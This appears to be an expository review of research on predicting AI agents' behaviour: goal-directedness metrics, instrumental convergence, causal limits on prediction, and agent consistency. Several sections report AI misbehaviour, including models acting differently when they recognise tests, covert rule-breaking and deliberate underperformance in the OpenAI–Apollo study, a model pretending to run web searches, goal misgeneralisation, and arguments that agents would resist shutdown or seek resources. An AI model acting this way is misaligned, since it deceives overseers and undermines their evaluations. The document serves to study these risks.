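With q = 0.7, the score is 0.36 bits. The highest score, about 0.53 bits, comes at q = 0.9, and this maximum is the agent's goal-directedness towards low fares. With q = 1, the score is minus infinity, because the observer has ruled out the more expensive ticket, which the agent picks one time in ten. An agent that picks at random scores 0, and one that always picks the cheaper ticket scores 1 bit.

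For a single decision, every least committed policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at large β the agent almost always picks the best option. The 90% agent has a β of ln 9, or about 2.2. The units of utility don't matter, because if U were 10 for the cheaper ticket instead of 1, β would be a tenth as large and the forecast would be the same. For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last one, then adjusts β until the model's average utility matches the agent's.

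The answer to the objection depends on what the utility function U may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness can get the highest possible score, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore recommend defining utility functions in terms of other things, such as where the agent ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

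They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other, while a cliff runs along the top row and a wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards it. In one experiment, they made between 10% and 90% of the agent's moves random. Its score fell towards zero as the randomness increased, both when they used the game's own reward as the utility function U and when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that fitted best.

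A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four in each direction from the corner. The agent's policy was always optimal, but its score against the game's reward fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The score from the neural network's search stayed higher because the optimal policy headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted it better than the game's reward did.

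The kind of search behind that second result selects a goal by looking at the agent's behaviour, so a high score shows that some goal in the set fits what the agent has already done. That goal may not predict new behaviour, so an observer who wants to use it for prediction should still check it on behaviour the search didn't use.

The measure also counts consistently working against a goal as goal-directedness towards it. An agent that always buys the more expensive ticket scores 1 bit for goal-directedness towards low fares, since knowing which fare is lower predicts its choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases. The measure cannot always distinguish means from ends either. If the booking agent can affect the user's arrival in Leeds only through the ticket it buys, it will score at least as high for goals about the ticket as for goals about the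 arrival. Using the measure also requires running other policies in the agent's environment, which is easy in a small grid but perhaps impossible for an agent working on the internet.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most general argument is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of decisions grows. They conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

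A forecaster can accept most of this. Whether the mouse wants "any cheese" or "that piece" matters only if the two goals predict different moves in some maze the mouse will enter. If someone swaps the cheese for a different piece, the forecaster has to work out how well the mouse's past behaviour predicts what it will do under the new conditions. The argument from competition is a bigger problem for forecasting in practice, because agents that buy things will often deal with other agents.

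### Do language models pursue the goals they receive?

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the same low score to an agent that tries hard and fails as to one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]),

where R is the agent's result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it could get by using its relevant abilities in full. If random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model could manage 17 cm but builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

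The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025 on tasks with toy blocks in a text-based simulation. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained some error. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers also asked it to report the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

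Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, and most of the others fell clearly short on some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. So anyone who knew one of these models' instructions and abilities and assumed it would do its best would have overestimated its performance. The much more capable models that have since replaced them may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues also measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following some other tendency from its training, such as finishing quickly, which might be quite predictable.

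In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, find its way through grids to a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Someone who knew only the official goal would not have predicted these detours, which Arghal and colleagues suggest happen because the model associates keys with progress in games.

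To look for the beliefs behind the model's mistakes, they also trained a small neural network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where on the grid the model seemed to represent itself, the walls and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This fits Dennett's picture of an agent that acts rationally on false beliefs. But there were only four possible moves, and often more than one was right, so some of these matches may be coincidences. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction.

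### Predicting a stronger player

All these methods require the observer to work out which actions would serve the goal. That becomes impossible when the agent is much better at the task than the observer. In Yudkowsky's chess example, a novice who watches a master play another novice can't foresee the master's moves, but can be almost certain that the master will win.

Suppose that at each turn the novice sees five moves that the master seems equally likely to make. This is about 2.3 bits of uncertainty per move, or 93 bits over a game of 40 moves. If the novice is 99% sure that the master will win, the uncertainty about the result is 0.08 bits. Some uncertainty about the moves is unavoidable, because if the novice could predict every move the master would make in any position, he could make those moves himself and play just as well.

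A machine could choose each move at random, using the probabilities the novice assigns to the master's moves. If those probabilities are accurate, the machine's moves will be about as hard for the novice to predict as the master's were. But the machine will play far worse, because it will often pick moves that look good only to a novice. So the novice's confidence in the master comes from knowing that she wants to win and is good at choosing moves that lead to a win, not from his forecasts of her moves. He can learn this from her record without understanding any of her games.

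To predict whether the master will win, the novice must be right about her goal. If she is playing her six-year-old nephew, she may prefer to lose. The novice must also know something about her opponent, since the result is hard to predict when two masters are equally strong.

The forecast that a chess master will win is also reassuring because the rules restrict how the master can do it. A user who asks a very capable booking agent to find a ticket for under £80 may be right to expect a ticket. But if the agent gets it in a way she would never have thought of, its skill doesn't assure her that she would have approved of the method. The more an observer has to rely on predicting the outcome, the less she can say about whether the agent will stay within its limits.

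### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

A chess novice who can't follow a master's plan can still expect her not to give away her queen for nothing, because a queen is useful for almost any plan. Similarly, an observer can confidently predict that a train-booking agent will search the timetable without knowing whether it is looking for the lowest fare, the fastest journey or the fewest changes, because all three goals require that search. The observer may still be unable to say which train the agent will choose.

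Omohundro and Bostrom extended this reasoning to advanced AI, in an argument now known as instrumental convergence. An intelligent machine might have almost any final goal, but whatever the goal is, the machine is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off, if it becomes more capable, and if it has more resources and better technology. According to the finality argument, the machine is also more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps that goal. Bostrom concluded that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue all these things. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π might try to acquire unlimited resources and remove people who could get in its way.

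If the argument is right, people can predict some of the most important things about an agent without knowing its goal. Gallow objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. A forecaster has to consider the effort and risk of seeking resources, and what else the agent could do instead.

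To test the argument, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. He assigns each way the world might turn out a random number for how much she wants it. The numbers are independent, with the same average and an equal chance of falling above or below it. The value to Sia of any act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each outcome. Of any two acts, each is equally likely to have the higher value. If Sia has to choose between acquiring resources and doing something else, a forecaster can therefore do no better than 50%.

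With three or more options, some acts become more likely than others. One act might lead to a certain outcome, and another to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The uncertain act's value is an average of four random numbers, and high and low ones tend to cancel out. If the numbers are normally distributed, its value varies half as much as the certain act's. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best option or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

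Gallow also finds that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait for one of four others. Each of the five is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so there is an 80% chance that she will wait. Gallow argues that this tendency is different from a desire for power or survival, though it looks like one. For example, suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing can lead to more choices, so under some assumptions about how she plans, she is much more likely to play.

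Gallow partly confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, that Sia will often preserve her desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require her to do so. Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

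How well an observer can predict an agent's choice depends on how strongly different goals converge on the same option. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three cases, in which an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose an option as the alternative, more likely to choose it, or certain to choose it. An option that such an agent would choose 51% of the time counts as more likely, but knowing this reduces the observer's uncertainty only from 1 bit to 0.9997 bits. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

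Gallow's random desires are rather strange. How much Sia wants to calculate a trillion digits of π if she has taken over a power station is unrelated to how much she wants to calculate them if she hasn't. Real goals usually don't depend on most such details. If a machine cares only about the number of digits, a power station would probably help, and the argument for convergence regains much of its force. Gallow could reply that this assumes something about what the machine wants, and that he was asking what follows without such an assumption. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports his position and argues that assumptions about how a system is built may also matter.

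Instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an observer already knows something about the agent's goals and what it would have to give up. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent called Sia has only one goal, which is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Collecting resources or improving her own mind would only delay the delivery, so an observer who knew this could predict that she would do neither. If her goal were to deliver as much milk as possible over the next hundred years, the observer should expect her to be more interested in acquiring money and cows and in staying switched on.

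## How far does past behaviour predict what an agent will do in new conditions?

Someone who knows that an agent wants only to fetch a quart of milk can predict a good deal about it, but a person assessing a real agent usually has only a record of its behaviour and has to infer its goal and beliefs from that. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of goal and beliefs. If the booking agent buys a ticket for the last train of the evening, it may be seeking the lowest fare regardless of the meeting, or it may be trying to get the user there on time but have the wrong date. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that different combinations might even give the same predictions in every situation the observer cares about, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

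Experiments can help an observer tell the explanations apart. If the user corrects the date and the agent still buys the evening ticket, the second explanation looks doubtful. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the observer can see everything relevant and design the environments, and that the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly.

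In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer can predict about an agent in conditions where nobody has watched it.

### What the observer knows

Bellot and colleagues assume that a world model guides the agent. A world model represents how things in the environment affect one another, and the agent makes whichever decision the model predicts will turn out best. They write it as a structural causal model,

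M = ⟨V, U, F, P⟩.

V is the set of variables that an observer can record, and U is the set of hidden influences. F contains a function for each variable in V that calculates its value from other variables and hidden influences. P gives the probabilities of the hidden influences. The real environment has one such model, M, and the agent has its own, M̂, which may be different. The agent only has to behave as if it contained M̂, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) supports this assumption by proving that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

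The agent observes a context C, makes a decision D and receives a utility Y between 0 and 1. It chooses the decision with the highest expected Y according to M̂. For every decision d, the observer knows P_d(V), the probability distribution of the recorded variables, including the utility, after that decision. In effect, the observer has unlimited data from the familiar environment but does not know the functions in either model.

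Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision in the familiar environment (P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d). All these assumptions make the observer's task easier, because the agent is competent and rational and the observer has a perfect record of its behaviour.

The environment becomes new when something changes how one or more variables get their values. In the simplest case, an outside influence fixes a set of variables Z at the values z, which Bellot and colleagues write as do(z). This differs from selecting past cases where Z happened to equal z, because do(z) sets Z to z in every case, including those where it would have had other values.

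### The main theorem

The theorem gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision, d\*, in the new environment. It compares the worst result that the agent could expect from some other decision, d, with the best that it could expect from d\*:

Low(d) = m(d) p(d) / (p(d) + q(d)),

High(d\*) = (m(d\*) p(d\*) + q(d\*)) / (p(d\*) + q(d\*)).

Here m(d) is the average utility after decision d among familiar cases with context c and Z equal to z, and p(d) is the probability that c and z occur together after d. The last quantity, q(d), is 1 − P_d(z), where P_d(z) is the probability of z alone after d. The observer can rule out d\* if and only if

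Low(d) − High(d\*) > 0 for at least one other decision d.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

So q(d) is the share of past cases in which Z had some other value. The record doesn't show what would have happened in those cases if Z had been z, so Low is calculated as if they would all have gone badly, and High as if they would all have gone well. If there is no context to account for, both denominators equal 1. Then, if the agent's decision does not affect Z and z held in half the past cases or fewer, the observer cannot rule out anything, however one-sided the results were.

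The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, one can construct two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different decisions. A better statistical method would not help, because the data cannot show which model is correct.

### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and Z is the patient's blood pressure, also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which patients do well under each treatment, first in familiar conditions and then in the new conditions according to two possible world models.

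| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Familiar conditions: treatment 0 / 1 | New conditions, model A: 0 / 1 | New conditions, model B: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share doing well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

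Both models predict the same results in familiar conditions, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1, and an observer couldn't tell which model it had. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but one with model B switches to treatment 0. The models give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different predictions for the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond with a blood pressure of 1.

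In familiar conditions, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and do well on treatment 1, so Low(1) is 0.4. For treatment 0, 20% have a blood pressure of 1 and do well, and the record has no outcomes for another 60%, so High(0) is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Low(1) − High(0) is −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Low(0) − High(1) is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either. Model B is the extreme case, since in Model B treatment 1 scores exactly 0.4 below treatment 0.

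Predictions improve if the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and among them treatment 1 worked for 90% and treatment 0 for 10%. Low(1) would be 0.81 and High(0) would be 0.19, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

### Two booking agents and a refund tool

Suppose two booking agents, A and B, both aim to get the user to Leeds on time at the lowest final cost. For six months, they make identical purchases. The developer then gives both of them a tool that cancels tickets and claims refunds. In A's world model, refunds are free, while in B's they carry a £10 fee. Each has bought a £71 ticket when the fare for the same train falls to £64. A cancels and buys again, expecting to save £7. B keeps its ticket because it expects to lose £3 by changing. The refund fee had no effect on any earlier purchase,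 so the developer could not have found this difference in the six months of records.

The theorem is about changed conditions, not new tools, but we can represent the tool as a variable that is 1 when refunds are available and 0 when they are not. As P_d(z) approaches zero, Low approaches 0 and High approaches 1 for every decision. The observer therefore cannot rule anything out for an agent that has never had the tool.

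The agents could also diverge because their goals differ. Suppose both know that refunds are free, but A aims to get the user to Leeds, while B aims to get a booking confirmation at the lowest final charge. Until the tool arrives, both goals require the same purchase. Afterwards, B buys a ticket, gets the confirmation and cancels, so the user pays nothing but has no seat. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent like B, which keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for something its trainers didn't want. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

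### What makes the range narrower or wider

Bellot and colleagues show that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make, provided that the agent is grounded in each of them. A week's trial of the refund tool would probably distinguish the two booking agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a more optimistic theorem for agents whose utility the observer knows. If such an agent always chose optimally as the environment changed, its behaviour would reveal its exact causal model of everything that influences the utility. For less reliable agents, however, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a model can account for all the observed behaviour and still be wrong about the environment.

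Knowing something about causes also helps the observer predict what the AI will do. In the medical example, the observer cannot generalise from patients whose blood pressure is already 1, because a hidden factor such as fitness might affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. If there were no such factor, and the AI's model reflected this, those patients would be a fair sample. All of them do well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0, so the observer could rule out the AI choosing treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that even a weaker assumption, that one recorded variable accounts for the connection, gives tighter bounds.

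Less favourable assumptions make the range wider. The table gives the lowest advantage each treatment could have over the other in the AI's estimation. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other's number is above zero, and −1 means the data are no help.

| Assumptions in the medical example | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, AI grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
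| Same, but the AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with blood pressure 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row gives a general result. If an observer knows only that some variable will behave differently, no amount of past data can rule out any decision by the agent.

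These are worst-case bounds, which Bellot and colleagues list as a possible limitation. An observer might reasonably think that model B is a strange view of medicine and that the AI probably has something closer to model A. The theorem does not take this into account, because it treats every model that fits the data alike. It therefore shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee predictions in new conditions, not that those predictions will usually fail. The theory also leaves out feedback between variables and anything the agent might report about its own plans. It would need changing for an agent whose training made it refuse harmful actions whatever their expected utility.

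### Safety, fairness and harm

Weak predictability is the part of the theorem that is useful for safety, because an assessor can rule out dangerous options without knowing which train the booking agent will choose. But the guarantee holds only when the new conditions are close enough to familiar ones. Bellot and colleagues conclude that developers should work on designing and inferring world models rather than rely on watching what agents do.

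The result for fairness is more negative. Under the paper's definition, an agent regards a decision as fair to a person if it would expect the same utility were the person in a different group. Suppose the average utility for people in one group is 0.6. The agent's estimate for the same people in the other group could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the average, this range includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that an agent regards its decisions as unfair, or as even approximately fair. This result concerns only the agent's own view, and people can still measure whether its decisions leave one group worse off.

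An observer can learn somewhat more from behaviour about harm, defined as making someone worse off than another decision would have. In the medical example, treatment 1 harms only type 3 patients, who are 20% of the total. No patient receives both treatments, so an observer who sees 60% do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0 can only say that treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40% of patients. The paper's general formula can't be quite right, because it implies certain harm when both decisions always succeed, but the standard limits on the probability that two events both occur support the same broad conclusion.

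### Agents that can recognise a test

A test is most informative if the agent would behave the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to tell a test from real use. If an agent has this ability, signs of being tested become one more variable that changes between the observed environment and the new one.

Suppose the booking agent overspends in 0.1% of runs that it classifies as tests and in 2% of all others. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real bookings for tests, it will overspend in about 0.12% of tests and 1.9% of real bookings. Running ten times as many tests would make the 0.12% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. The bias can also go the other way, because an agent might behave worse in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

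In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published an early study of this problem. They trained OpenAI models to reason, before starting a task, about written rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But in their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers added such reasoning and more when the researchers removed it. The training may therefore have worked less well than it appeared to.

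Newer models are better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them where each came from. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

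Both studies asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise but not whether they would think about it unprompted. Developers often look instead for models' own remarks about being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showing that this method can mislead. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, spontaneous mentions of evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while detection when the testers asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in tests and in real use, but warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware.

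Looking inside the models has not solved the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models differed between test prompts and real ones, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of this difference. The internal signal was almost useless for predicting which responses would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods on a model built so that they would know when it had recognised a test, and none of the methods reliably detected that recognition.

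In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were in real use still gave a probability of between 15% and 55% that they were in a test.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which the effects differed in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation changed openly available models' answers only slightly, if at all. An assessor who doesn't know the size or direction of the bias cannot simply correct for it. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

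Williams and colleagues tried to make tests resemble real use by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier one. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But the method badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one closely enough. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. For example, conversations from before the booking agents had the refund tool would give them no occasion to use it.

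## How predictable are current agents in practice?

Current agents are hardest to predict in unfamiliar conditions, but they can also surprise people on tasks they have already attempted several times. How often this happens depends on whether one wants to predict what the agent will achieve, how it will do so, or whether it will stay within its limits.

### Whether the task gets done

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

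Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where the providers allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the providers' servers. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

C is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A forecaster who knows only the agent's success rate p on the task would receive an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p), so C is high when such a forecaster would do well. Five runs slightly overestimate C, since an agent with a 50% success rate would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

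Suppose two booking agents both succeed on 80% of requests. The first handles every journey within England and fails on every journey to Scotland, while the second has an 80% chance of success on any request. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. If a user gives the second agent the same request five times, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A user can learn that the first agent fails on journeys to Scotland and book those herself, but she can't predict when the second agent will fail.

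Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so results might differ for other tasks or designs.

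The agents usually coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. But many models were sensitive to rewording, and might succeed when a customer asked to "cancel my subscription" and fail when she asked to "end my plan". Predicting whether an agent will succeed may therefore require knowing how the user phrased the request as well as what she wants.

Rabanser and colleagues' scores for "predictability" concern the agent's confidence in its own work, not an observer's forecasts. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, which is too late to help a user decide whether to delegate the task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were not consistently better at rating their successes above their failures, and on GAIA some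 of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. A booking agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user decide which bookings to check.

High consistency doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict an agent before seeing it work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both models would score 1 for outcome consistency, but AISI's prediction was correct only for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the test's designers knew the goal and the tools.

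AISI published that result in December 2026, with several caveats. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The 12 successes are also a fairly small sample, since a model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

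### Systematic errors and random ones

If an agent always makes the same mistake, an observer can learn to expect it. If its mistakes vary from run to run, even a long record gives only probabilities. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the booking agent should get its user to Leeds at 10.30. One version always gets her there 20 minutes late. Another is equally likely to get her there 20 minutes early or 20 minutes late. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the first version's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. A third version is equally likely to get her there on time or 40 minutes late. It is 20 minutes late on average, so its average squared error of 800 is half bias and half variance.

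Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

This is 0 for the first version, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For software repairs, they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models.

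In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this pattern, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. But when the researchers set the models to allow more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it. An observer could still treat an unusually long run as a warning that the result is less certain.

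The effect of model size on incoherence depended on how difficult the questions were. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

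A rise in incoherence doesn't necessarily make a model harder to predict, because incoherence is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, while a large one has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, but variance falls by more than half, so the large model's answers are easier to forecast.

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct goal was known exactly. They trained small language models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

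f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl. The models learned from examples of single steps. In the test, they had to take many steps in a row, each starting from where the last had left them. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

This experiment distinguishes having the wrong goal from pursuing the right one erratically, which is hard to do with an ordinary language model. But it is only a rough guide to current agents. Training taught the models to copy individual steps and didn't reward them for reaching the bottom, so they didn't learn from it how to recover after drifting off course. Developers often reward agents for completing a whole task, which may teach them to correct their mistakes.

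Averaging several answers can reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues combined E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. The booking agent could use a similar method to choose a train, but it can't average repeated ticket purchases.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is open to dispute because most of their tests had a known correct answer and offered little to an agent with some other aim, so a wrong goal had few chances to affect the results. The researchers don't think the training objectives for these tasks were meaningfully wrong, but they worry that if developers do train for the wrong objective, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink.

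An agent with a fixed goal can also produce inconsistent results. A booking agent that seeks the lowest fare by any means might buy a ticket for the last train in one run, claim a false student discount in another and book a slow coach in a third. Its choices would look erratic if judged by the user's arrival time, but someone who knew its goal could have expected choices like these.

### How the agent does it

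Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were fairly consistent in which types of action they took, but less consistent in the order they took them. The amount of text the models generated, and so the cost, also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. These comparisons rely on the agent's own log, which may leave out much of what happens. For instance, if an agent runs a script, the log may record only the command, not the files the script reads or the websites it contacts.

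*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead monitored agents from outside. The software runs an agent in an isolated virtual computer and records every program the agent starts, file it opens and network address it contacts. The researchers gave 77 tasks to agents using three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran each task three times.

To compare two runs, the researchers calculated what share of the activity involved each command, file and address. A similarity of 1 means the shares were identical, and 0 means the runs had no commands, files or addresses in common. For GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. When the researchers replaced one or two of the runs with runs of a very different task, the average fell to 0.30. So knowing the task helps an observer predict which resources the agent will use,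 but leaves a good deal uncertain.

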